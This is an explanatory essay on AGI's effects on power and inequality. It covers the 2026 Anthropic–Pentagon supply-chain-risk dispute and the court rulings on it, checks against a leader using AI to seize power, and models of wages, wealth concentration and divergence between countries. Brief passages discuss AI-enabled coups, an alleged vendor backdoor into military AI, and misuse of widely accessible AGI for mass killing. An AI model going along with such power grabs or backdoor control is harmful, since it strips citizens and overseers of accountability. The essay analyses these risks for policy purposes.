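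On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or might use a law on essential production to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March.

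The government's best argument is that voters did not elect Anthropic's chief executive and cannot remove him. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government, argues that decisions about war should stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. It adds that a supplier who can withhold or alter an important technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage. Like the worry about hidden loyalties, this is a reason an army should not depend on software that someone else controls.

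Anthropic accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On this view, a company may decide what it sells, and the government may not punish it for refusing a sale.

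Two courts have reached different conclusions about two parallel designations. On 27 August the district court in California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. The only written justification was a four-page memo, and by then the government had backed away from the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude in military systems. The judge also thought officials could hardly have feared sabotage, since they had threatened to declare Claude essential and kept negotiating for it. But the ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

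On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, which Hegseth had made under a 2018 procurement law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that using Claude was a security risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, the other two judges had stressed how unpredictable AI is, and one of them, Neomi Rao, called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is true of Claude, but the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other companies' models, so unpredictability is a poor reason for excluding Anthropic alone.

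In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

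### Who should set the limits?

Neither court had to decide whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance. A company's contract is a weak way to prevent such surveillance. The district court found that Anthropic could not enforce its restrictions technically or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. If officials had secretly broken the terms, Anthropic would probably never have known. Hegseth also told the company that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns.

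Courts have more authority than companies, but they are slow and often defer to the government on national security. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, partly because the country was at war. Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* sensibly argues that judges should defer to officials who use real expertise, rather than to any official who mentions security. But judges can rule only on cases that people bring, and people rarely sue over surveillance they don't know about.

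An elected legislature has the best claim to set limits on how a government uses AI, since it can bind every supplier and voters can replace its members. Allowing "all lawful uses" is reasonable if the law is good, but it offers little protection where lawmakers have not caught up with the technology or the executive ignores them. In those cases a supplier's refusal still has some value, as a soldier's does. As AI replaces soldiers and officials, the people who build it may be among the last who can refuse, which makes it more worrying if a government can ruin a company for refusing. It would be just as worrying if a company could switch off a government's defences whenever it disagreed with a policy.

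### Rivals, employees and existing law

Competition among the companies trying to build AGI makes a takeover by any one of them less likely. If one company's chief executive tried to seize power, a government could use rival systems to detect and resist the attempt. Competition offers much less protection against a head of government, who can buy from whichever company places the fewest restrictions on use. This protection could also fail if one company gained a decisive lead, or if a government merged the leading projects, citing national security.

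Employees can also object. In 2018 about 4,000 Google workers signed a letter against the company's work on Maven, and Google let the contract lapse. Palantir later became a main supplier of Maven, and in 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman, and he was back within days. They had used their influence to restore a chief executive whom the board was trying to hold to account. In 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, a competitor. All these employees had influence because their companies needed them. A company whose AI did its research would need its employees less, and could keep a secret project to a very small team.

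Coups are illegal, and soldiers in many countries have a duty to refuse clearly criminal orders. South Korea's constitution let parliament cancel martial law by majority vote, but the vote ended the crisis only because enough soldiers let legislators through and President Yoon then accepted the result. Laws written for human soldiers would need counterparts for AI, such as a requirement that military systems reject unlawful orders from anyone, including the president. Engineers would then have to build systems that can do this even when lawyers disagree about what is lawful.

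These obstacles make a sudden AI-enabled coup look unlikely while governments and companies still rely on large numbers of people. They offer less protection against gradual change, because each step, such as a new camera network or a smaller civil service, may be popular and legal.

### If everyone had AGI

Giving more people access to AGI makes it harder for one group to dominate. Journalists could use it to search government records, opposition parties could check official claims, and other companies could notice an attack. Open-weight models widen access the most, because nobody can withdraw them once people have downloaded them. But power would still be unequal, because someone with a million chips can run far more copies of a model than someone with one, and the owner of the best private model may still be well ahead.

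Wide access also helps people who want to do harm. Suppose one person in ten million would use AGI to attempt a mass killing, and each attempt had a 1% chance of success. If 1,000 people had access, the chance of a successful attack would be about one in a million. If a billion people had access, we would expect about 100 attempts and one success. These figures are invented, and they ignore defenders, who would also have AGI. But some attacks, such as releasing a dangerous virus, may be much easier to carry out than to stop.

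Restricting AGI to 1,000 people would nearly remove that danger, but it would create another, because those people might include a president or chief executive who wanted to keep power permanently. The two dangers resemble the absent and despotic Leviathans that Bullock and colleagues describe.

One option between these extremes is for a company to let millions of people use a model over the internet while keeping the model on its own computers, where it can watch for misuse and cut off dangerous users. That spreads the benefits of AGI, but the company could also cut off a newspaper or a political party. Davidson and colleagues suggest sharing the most capable systems among several independent bodies, so that a legislature or an outside auditor, for example, would have AI as good as the executive's.

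Developers could also restrict particular abilities instead of whole systems. They could block help with designing viruses, which hardly any citizens need, and still let people check their government by using AGI to read budgets, find legal precedents and spot fabricated evidence. These restrictions are easiest to enforce when a company runs the model itself, because people who download an open-weight model can often remove its safeguards.

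## What would AGI do to wages and wealth within a country?

AGI could change who gets paid even if nobody used it to seize power. If companies bought it simply because it cost less than staff, wages might fall and income might move to the machines' owners. The size of these effects would depend on how completely machines could replace people and how much human work the economy still needed.

Korinek (2024) explains in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* that before the Industrial Revolution, land was scarce and populations grew until most people earned barely enough to survive. Then machines multiplied much faster than people did. Workers became the scarce input in production, and average pay in advanced countries rose about twentyfold. AGI with capable robots could end that scarcity, because firms could manufacture substitutes for workers.

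### Helping workers or replacing them

Economists often treat production as a set of tasks that people or machines can do. Take an accountant who spends 20 hours a week entering figures, 10 hours checking them and 10 hours advising clients. If AI enters the figures, she can serve twice as many clients in the same time. Her firm will need more accountants if lower prices more than double its business, and fewer if business grows by less than that.

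At this stage AI helps the accountant, although it may already have replaced a junior colleague who only entered figures. If it can later check the figures and advise clients too, the firm no longer needs the accountant, and she has to compete with the software on price.

### What happens when capital grows

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily firms can use machines instead of workers. If it is 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to the cost of machines leads firms to use about 2% more machines per worker. In a country where workers start with 60% of national income, a standard formula gives

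labour share = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4kʳ),

where k is the multiple by which capital per worker has grown, and r is 1 minus 1/elasticity.

Suppose capital per worker grows tenfold and r is 0.5. Then kʳ is about 3.16, and the labour share falls from 60% to about 32%. But output per worker rises to about 3.5 times its old level, so wages rise from 0.6 to about 1.12 times the old output per worker, an increase of about 87%. The table shows how the result changes with the elasticity.

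| Elasticity | r | Labour share after capital grows tenfold | Change in output | Change in wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 94% | +56% | +144% |
| 1 | 0 | 60% | +151% | +151% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 32% | +248% | +87% |
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 1 | 13% | +360% | 0% |

Wages do not fall in any row. More capital usually makes each worker more productive, and at worst it makes no difference. The first row is probably closest to the past. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel, cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies. The review found that capital has not been a close substitute for labour in the United States.

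### Why wages could fall

The formula assumes that the country gets more machines but that they can't do anything new. But wages can fall once machines start taking over workers' tasks. Machines take over tasks in this way in the scenario that the UN's scientific panel cited from *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), in which output rises about tenfold and the labour share drops towards zero.

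Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them, and assume that automation starts with the tasks that need the least. People can do every task, and the economy needs all of them. In one example, the economy has a fixed ten units of capital per worker. Automation raises wages at first, because it puts plentiful machines to use and makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. But after machines can do about 83% of tasks, workers crowd into the few that remain, and pay falls by about 85%.

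The fall ends when machines can do ten out of every eleven tasks. At that point, with ten machines per worker, a worker is no scarcer than a machine and earns the same. Labour's share of income is one-eleventh, or about 9%.

The UN panel's summary makes the change sound more abrupt than it is in this example. Output grows elevenfold relative to an economy with no automation. By Korinek and Suh's formula, output is already about eight times that baseline when wages peak, and it rises by only about another third as wages collapse to their pre-automation level. The panel's starting labour share of around 60% is closer to the 66% in a separate simulation, in which the capital stock can grow.

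In that simulation, machines learn to do every task within either 20 years or five. In both cases, wages collapse before machines reach that point, after only about three years in the faster one. Capital then keeps growing while the number of workers does not, so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

Korinek and Suh also simulate less extreme futures. If machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year and wages grow almost as fast. If a burst of automation leaves some tasks that machines can't do, wages collapse but begin to recover after about nine years, when the country has built enough machines to make workers scarce again.

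The 85% figure illustrates how the model works and is not a forecast. In another example, with one unit of capital per worker and tasks that substitute for one another more easily, the same formula gives a wage fall of just under a third. Wages rise before they fall in both examples, so a long rise does not guarantee that they will keep growing. With ten units of capital per worker, wages grow fastest shortly before they drop.

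### When compute sets the wage

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) asks what happens in the long run if AGI can do all valuable work and the supply of compute keeps growing. Restrepo is a Yale economist who also sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council.

He separates "bottleneck" work, which must keep expanding for the economy to grow, from "supplementary" work, which need not expand. Producing energy and food is probably bottleneck work, while crafts and hospitality may be supplementary. Compute eventually does all the bottleneck work. People may keep some supplementary work, but only because they do it for less than the compute would cost.

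Suppose an AI doing a nurse's job would use compute that could otherwise produce $50,000 worth of goods a year. No hospital would pay a nurse more than that, and competition between hospitals would keep pay from falling much below it. If the country then doubled its compute, output would nearly double, but the nurse would still earn $50,000. Once there was enough compute to do 99 times as much work as the whole population, wages would make up at most 1% of national income.

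AGI could exist for years before there was enough compute to replace billions of workers. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations per second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10²¹, which is equivalent to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. The wait may be shorter than these figures suggest, because the world has added a lot of compute since the 2023 estimate and AI may do many jobs with far less computation than a brain uses.

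If compute is scarce, automation spreads gradually and workers have time to move to other tasks. If compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better software, each breakthrough can suddenly cut some workers' pay, while those whose tasks can't yet be automated temporarily earn much higher wages.

Restrepo also argues that total wages would end up higher than before AGI, which seems to contradict an 85% fall. He reasons that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to produce. If they stay in the wider economy instead, they must be earning at least as much there as they could in the zone.

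The two results differ because in Restrepo's main argument workers need only their skills to produce things, whereas in Korinek and Suh's example workers are well paid at the peak because each of them works with a lot of capital. Anyone who set up a zone without AGI would have to outbid AGI companies for buildings, machinery and land. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if other resources are scarce. He replies that wages plus the income from those resources would still rise, but somebody who owns none of them would have only wages, which could fall.

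### What could keep wages up?

A few tasks that still need humans may limit how much AGI can increase output. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a 2026 paper by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, who think such "weak links" could greatly slow the growth that AI brings. Suppose planning a house extension takes nine days of drawing and calculation and one day of site inspection. If AI does the drawing and calculation instantly, the same staff can plan up to ten times as many extensions. Their pay could rise a great deal if customers wanted them all. If customers wanted only three times as many, 70% of the staff would have to look for other work, and competition for the remaining jobs would push down inspectors' pay.

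People may also want some services from other people even when a machine can provide them. Suppose workers receive 60% of output before AGI, and AGI makes output ten times larger. If people then spend 20% of their income on human performers, carers, priests and so on, and all of it goes to wages, the labour share can't fall below 20%. Total wages would rise from 0.6 to at least 2 times the original output, so they would more than triple. If people spend only 2% of their income this way and workers earn nothing elsewhere, wages fall by two-thirds.

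Nobody knows which figure is more accurate. Restrepo thinks that enough compute could make up for the lack of a human touch, and asks whether parents would refuse a better diagnosis for a sick child because a machine made it. He is probably right about diagnosis, but people go to live concerts partly because the musicians are human. Governments can also reserve some jobs for people, such as judging court cases. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough of them would keep wages growing even after full automation became possible.

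New kinds of work offer less protection. Korinek and Suh argue that a new job is usually a new combination of old abilities. For example, "prompt engineers", who write instructions for AI, define a goal, draft text, read the result and decide whether to try again. People did all of these things before the job existed, and a machine that could already do them could also do the job.

Wages in these models measure what a worker can buy, so an 85% fall already allows for the cheaper goods that AGI should bring. Cheaper production does not create more land, however, so rent could still rise. A family with $15,000 a year could manage if rent cost $10,000 and everything else cost $4,000, but not if demand for land from robot factories and data centres pushed its rent up to $15,000.

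### What has happened to jobs so far

The most detailed American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used records from the payroll company ADP to follow firms that together employed between 3.5 and 5 million people. It found no sign of job losses across the economy up to June 2026. Employment at these firms had risen by about 6% since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

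Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had, and base pay changed little.

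Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on how people use Anthropic's Claude. Young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where users hand whole tasks to Claude, and was flat or rising where users mostly use it to help with their own work. The task model would predict this pattern. AI may be better at replacing a graduate's textbook knowledge than the judgement a colleague has built up over twenty years.

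According to Fortune (2026), critics objected as soon as the first version of the study appeared in August 2025. One objection was that higher interest rates had caused the drop in hiring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that interest rates did not explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more than other hiring, and the gap has kept widening long after rates peaked.

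Other doubts are harder to dismiss. The gap between more and less exposed occupations had already widened at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. It shrinks after accounting for each occupation's education requirements, and it is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report all this and do not claim that AI caused the gap. They note that a 2026 study by Tucker found a similar pattern by age and industry in government records, but they say that results vary across the wider research.

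The Danish studies cited by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which found almost no effect, may be consistent with the American figures. If young people in exposed jobs make up 3% of a workforce, a 19% shortfall among them reduces total employment by less than 0.6%, a drop that is easy to miss in national figures. Danish employers may also have responded differently, and AI has improved since those studies.

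Companies' announcements are a worse guide than either set of data. The UN panel warns of "AI washing", in which firms exaggerate what their AI does, particularly when they blame layoffs on it.

The American figures are a plausible early sign that AI is replacing some junior staff. They can't show whether wages would collapse under AGI, because in almost every occupation people still do tasks that AI can't.

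### Who would own the machines?

If wages became a small part of national income, people's living standards would depend mostly on what they own. The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate over generations, because the rich save more of their income and earn better returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because when the rich built more factories, each factory earned less and its workers earned more, which limited inequality. Full automation would remove that limit, because new robots would stay useful without workers to operate them.

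Wealth is already much less equal than income. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% held no shares in 2022.

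The poorer half of Americans keep about half their wealth in property, usually their own homes, which robots and data centres don't need. Many of the fastest-growing AI companies are private, so ordinary savers can't easily buy a stake. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

The gap could then widen by itself. Suppose Anna has $1 million, Ben has $10,000, and neither can earn a wage. Both get a 10% return, but Anna can live on a fifth of her income and reinvest the rest, while Ben has to spend four-fifths of his, so her wealth grows by 8% a year and his by 2%. After 30 years she is more than 550 times as rich as he is, up from 100 times. If large investors also earned higher returns than small ones, the gap would grow faster.

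Today people can get a well-paid job or start a company. Trammell and Patel expect both options to disappear, since AI would do the jobs and found the companies. A child's prospects would then depend on how much wealth their parents passed on. Heirs have often spent their family's fortune, but trusts can already prevent this, and Trammell and Patel expect more families to use them. They suggest that the Gini coefficient for income could reach 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

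*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) criticises Trammell and Patel's essay for mixing several separate questions, including how easily machines can replace workers and how fast equipment wears out. The second matters because owners have to pay for replacements out of their income. Suppose a firm pays its staff $5 million and its robots bring in another $20 million, but it spends $15 million of that replacing worn-out robots. Workers receive only 20% of the firm's total income (the labour share), but the owners have just $5 million left to spend or reinvest, the same as the workers. Trammell and Patel expect equipment to wear out or become obsolete faster as technology advances, so a labour share close to zero might exaggerate how much the owners could keep.

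AI could also help small savers by giving them better advice and cheap ways to pool their money. And a low labour share creates no inequality if everyone owns an equal part of the capital. Norway's oil fund shows that a country can hold a great deal of wealth in common, though most countries would need a source other than oil (see "What could keep AGI accountable and spread its gains?").

Trammell and Patel's reasoning is sound if machines can replace all labour and governments do not intervene. If people still earn a fifth of national income from work that others want humans to do, those without capital could build some up from their wages. The figure of 0.95 is a rough guess because it depends on which assets AI makes more valuable.

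### Unequal access to AI agents

People who own no part of an AI company can still gain from using AI, but some will have much better AI than others. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) studies what this could mean for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks for a user. People may differ in whether they can get an agent, how good it is, and how many they can run.

The number of agents matters because running many of them is more like employing staff than owning a better tool. Suppose 100 small firms compete for 100 council contracts a year, each submits ten bids, and the council finds the bids equally good. On average, each firm wins one contract a year. If one firm then pays for enough agents to submit 1,000 bids, it will win about half of the contracts, and each of the others will win about one every two years. The other firms lose half their business even though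 their bids are as good as before, and the council gets no better service.

Real buyers would notice a flood of bids and might limit them. More agents don't always produce better work, either. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which the gains from adding agents shrank greatly when the agents were too alike, because they kept producing the same answers. But agents can negotiate directly with one another over rents, insurance claims or salaries, and the side with the better agent may win repeatedly. Someone who loses $20 in each of 50 negotiations loses $1,000 a year, and may never realise why.

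In several workplace studies, however, AI tools helped less experienced staff the most, which narrowed the gap between them and their colleagues. Sharp and colleagues doubt this would last once agents could run whole processes on their own, because firms would then need both groups less. Their argument is mostly theoretical because few people used capable agents at the time.

Much of the outcome will probably depend on the price of AI. The cost of running a model of a given quality has fallen quickly, so most people may soon be able to afford a competent agent. Such an agent could fill in a tax return or claim a benefit, which might help poorer people most because they now struggle with the paperwork alone. It would help less in a dispute with a landlord or an employer, who could pay for more and better agents.

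## Why might AGI widen the gap between rich and poor countries?

Most countries can rent AI agents but own little or none of the companies that make them. If AGI raised incomes mainly where those companies' owners live, it could undo some of the progress poorer countries have made in catching up with richer ones.

For most of the past two centuries, the countries that industrialised first pulled further ahead of the rest. According to the Center for Global Development's *Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality*, catch-up growth became stronger in the late 1980s, and since 2000 poorer countries have on average grown faster than richer ones.

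One reason is that copying technology is cheaper than inventing it. A poor country can buy sewing machines or build a mobile network without repeating the decades of research behind them. Trade also helped. Rich countries wanted cheap labour, so millions of people in China, Viet Nam, Bangladesh and elsewhere left farms, where an extra worker added little to output, to make clothes and electronics for export.

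Only some countries benefited much from this catching up, and average incomes in Asia and the Pacific still differ by a factor of about 200 (Schellekens, 2025, *The Next Great Divergence*). The catching up may also be fading. In January 2026 the World Bank estimated that about a quarter of developing economies had lower incomes per person than in 2019. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), where Schellekens is chief economist for Asia and the Pacific, warned in December 2025 that AI could start a new period of divergence.

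### How fast could the gap grow?

Suppose average income is $50,000 in a rich country and $5,000 in a poor one. If the rich country grows by 3.5% a year and the poor one by 2.5%, after 20 years their incomes are about $99,500 and $8,200. The rich country goes from 10 times as rich as the poor one to about 12 times as rich, and the absolute gap roughly doubles, from $45,000 to $91,300.

The difference in growth rates accounts for little of that doubling. If both countries had grown by 3.5% a year, the gap would still have reached about $89,500. To keep it from widening, the poor country would have had to grow by almost 13% a year. The ratio is therefore a better test of whether a country is falling behind. A country that falls behind can still make progress, and the average person in the poor country here ends up 64% better off.

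AGI could have much larger effects. If it raised growth to 10% a year in the rich country and 5% in the poor one, the ratio of their incomes would reach about 25 after 20 years. This example only illustrates what AGI might do, since no country that was already rich has ever grown by 10% a year for 20 years.

### Where would the profits go?

Suppose an insurance company in Ghana pays 100 clerks a total of $1.5 million a year, then replaces them with an American AI service that costs $1 million a year. The insurer saves $500,000, but $1 million that it used to pay Ghanaians now goes abroad. Ghana as a whole gains only if the clerks find other work that pays them a total of more than $1 million a year. Its government also loses the tax on their wages and can't easily tax the American company instead.

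How much of the $1 million is rent depends on competition. If only one company had AGI, it could charge the insurer almost $1.5 million and keep nearly all the savings from the switch. If many companies had it, the price would fall towards the cost of the chips and electricity. The price of using some frontier models has already fallen by more than 99%, according to *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), a note from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Barhoumi and colleagues still expect most of the rents to go to the firms and countries that use AI most intensively, because the cost of building frontier models keeps new competitors out.

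The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters (large groups of chips that work together), China had 15% and the rest of the world had 10%. These shares come from a dataset by Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, who count each cluster in the country where it is located, even though a company in Brazil, for example, can rent American chips over the internet. They estimate that the dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing power, but think the national shares are broadly representative. The research group Epoch AI dates the shares to May 2025, so they are more than a year old.

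Ownership is a better guide to who makes the money. By Epoch AI's count of chips, which misses some owners, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The profits go to shareholders, many of whom live outside the United States, but few live in poor countries.

The panel also counts "notable" new models by where their developers are based. In 2025 the United States had 59, China 35 and all other countries 13. Experts judge which models are notable, and the United Nations University, using a different report, gives 50 for the United States and 30 for China. Neither count measures income, and several Chinese developers give their best models away. American companies attracted $285.9 billion of private AI investment in 2025 and Chinese ones $12.4 billion, according to The Next Web (2026),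 yet the best American model led the best Chinese one by less than three percentage points. The investment figures leave out government money, which matters more in China.

Chip production is even more concentrated. ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to manufacture the most advanced chips, and Nvidia, in the United States, designs most of the chips for AI. The panel says each of these companies has at least 80% of the world market for its step in the process. Nvidia's share of all the AI compute in use is lower, at just over 60%, probably because Google and Amazon also design chips for themselves. In high-speed memory, cloud computing and paid access to AI models, the three largest companies in each market have a combined share of more than 60%.

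The rents from AGI might therefore go to several rich economies and China, instead of the United States alone. None of these bottlenecks is in a low-income country.

### When cheap labour stops being an advantage

Poor countries could lose export income even if they never bought any AI. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 2021 that AI could reverse what developing countries had gained from joining the world economy. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) applies this argument to AI that matches or surpasses people at economically valuable work. Many poorer countries export goods and services that take a lot of labour, because their labour is cheap. If machines can do the work for less, companies in rich countries may move it back home and automate it.

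Korinek and Stiglitz also expected AI to worsen these countries' terms of trade, meaning how much they can import for a given amount of exports. Suppose a Philippine company charges $12 for an hour of telephone support, and a box of imported medicine costs $24. Two hours of work pay for one box. If competition from AI forces the company to charge $4, a box takes six hours. The Philippines is then poorer in absolute terms, even if nobody has lost a job. But AI may also make medicine cheaper, and if the box fell to $8, the country would be no worse off.

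Factories face a similar threat from AI-controlled robots. The Center for Global Development cites an estimate that automation could eliminate up to 60% of jobs in Bangladesh's garment industry by 2030. That seems too high, since machines still struggle to handle soft cloth, but AGI might help engineers solve that problem. Automation might also help a Bangladeshi factory less than a German one, because replacing Bangladeshi workers would save much less in wages.

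Korinek and Stiglitz advised poorer countries to rely less on export manufacturing. They suggested developing farming and services too, and favouring technologies that make workers more productive over those that replace them. They also wanted reforms to the international economic system that would share the gains more widely. The advice on services has become harder to follow since 2021, because AI has improved fastest at office work.

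### Call centres in the Philippines and IT work in India

The Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.8 million people in 2024 and earned around $38 billion, roughly 8% of the country's GDP. India's technology industry, which writes and maintains software for companies around the world, employs more than five million. These services gave both countries export income that did not depend on building factories.

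Offshore service work such as customer support is unusually easy to automate because it mostly consists of speech and text, and clients already receive it over a network. As a hypothetical example, suppose an hour of customer support costs an American bank $35 in Ohio, $12 in Manila and $3 from an AI system. If the bank needs 100,000 hours a year, it saves $2.3 million by moving the work from Ohio to Manila. If AI can then handle 70% of the calls, Manila keeps at most 30,000 hours, and employing people there instead of in Ohio saves the bank only $690,000. The bank might then move the remaining, more difficult calls back to Ohio. If AI could handle every call, Manila's lower wages would no longer matter to the bank.

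At first, AI helped call-centre staff. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 support agents, most of them in the Philippines, as the agents' company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents resolved about 15% more problems per hour, so the company could have handled the same number of problems with about 13% fewer people.

Replacing staff entirely has proved harder. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 agents, but by 2025 it was recruiting people again because service quality had suffered. The Philippine industry still expected to add about 80,000 jobs that year.

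Prospects for India's IT industry looked worse by early 2026. The workforce of Tata Consultancy Services, the country's largest IT company, fell by 5% in six months, from about 613,000 in June 2025 to about 582,000 at the end of December. The company blamed its layoffs on a mismatch of skills and denied that AI was the cause. In February 2026, shares in Indian IT companies fell by about 6% in one day after Anthropic released tools for automating legal and other office work. That drop reflected investors' fears, which may not match what happens to workers, and IT companies can also make money by installing AI for their clients.

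These figures can't separate the effects of AI from those of weak demand or changes in strategy. But they cover the kind of work AGI would do best, and the workers have less protection than their counterparts in rich countries. Schellekens names Viet Nam and the Philippines as countries where people could lose jobs in vulnerable industries and the government lacks the money to support them.

### Why access to AI isn't enough

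Rich countries may also gain more because they can make better use of AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI distinguishes access, which a person may get with a cheap phone, from adoption, which involves changing how an organisation works. A hospital with an excellent diagnostic model still needs reliable electricity, digital records, staff who know when to trust the model, and surgeons to treat the patients it identifies.

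Earlier technologies followed this pattern. The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri found that inventions now reach poor countries sooner than they used to, but that the gap in how intensively rich and poor countries use them has grown. This helps to explain why incomes diverged even as technology spread.

Rich and poor countries start from very unequal positions. According to the Center for Global Development, 93% of people in high-income countries have internet access, compared with 27% in low-income countries. A fixed broadband connection costs 1% of average monthly income in high-income countries and 31% in low-income ones. According to UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence*, two in three people already use AI tools in some high-income economies, compared with about one in 20 in many low-income countries. Skills are scarce too. Schellekens reports that in Asia and the Pacific, only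 a quarter of people in towns and cities and fewer than a fifth in the countryside can use basic spreadsheet functions.

UNDP describes two gaps that could increase inequality between countries. The "capability gap" is the difference in how much countries can gain from AI. For example, a government with good data can use AI to spot a failing bus route or a disease outbreak, while one that keeps its records on paper can't. The "vulnerability gap" is the difference in how badly disruption from AI hurts them. A rich country can pay to retrain a clerk who loses their job, but a poor country may not have a register that shows who needs help, so an automated welfare system could miss the poorest people.

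UNDP's way of sorting the risks is sensible, but some of its numbers are hard to reconcile with other estimates. *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (UNDP, 2025) suggests that AI could add around two percentage points to annual growth in Asia and the Pacific, which would raise output by more than 20% over ten years. IMF economists, using a model of the world economy, expect output to rise by a few percent.

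### What does the IMF's model predict?

Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, estimated how much AI could raise each region's output over ten years. They assumed that a country's gain in productivity depends on three things:

- exposure, the share of its jobs that involve many tasks AI can do or help with (about 60% in advanced economies, 42% in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries);
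- preparedness, an index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation;
- access to chips, data and other AI technology.

They started with an estimate for a benchmark country and scaled it:

gain = benchmark gain × relative exposure × relative preparedness × access.

A country with half the benchmark's exposure and half its preparedness would get a quarter of the gain. If export controls also halved its access, it would get an eighth. Cerutti and colleagues then fed these gains into a model that includes trade, investment and government policy. With full access for everyone, output after ten years was higher by the following amounts.

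| Region | Large productivity gains | Small productivity gains |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies outside Europe, plus the UK, Norway and Iceland | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| European Union and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging markets in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Emerging markets in the rest of Asia, plus Russia | 3.0% | 1.0% |
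| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |

In a second scenario, emerging markets other than China and low-income countries had only half the access. Their gains fell by about one percentage point on average, and the American gain was more than three times that of low-income countries. In a third scenario, these countries became as well prepared as the best-prepared country in their group, which narrowed the difference but left much of it.

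The American gain in the first scenario is twice that of low-income countries, but AI of this kind would hardly change the relative income gap between countries. If those gains are applied to the incomes of $50,000 and $5,000, the ratio between them rises only from 10 to about 10.3 in a decade.

The model offers little evidence about AGI, however. Even its optimistic version assumes that AI raises American productivity by only 4.3% in ten years, whereas output rises about tenfold in Korinek and Suh's full-automation scenario. The model has no foreign ownership, so it doesn't account for the Ghanaian insurer's $1 million going to California. It also leaves out unemployment. These two omissions probably make the results too favourable to poor countries. The model may also understate what robots could do for a manufacturing country like China.

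*Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, similarly concludes that advanced economies gain more in the short run because they have more knowledge-based industries and are better prepared.

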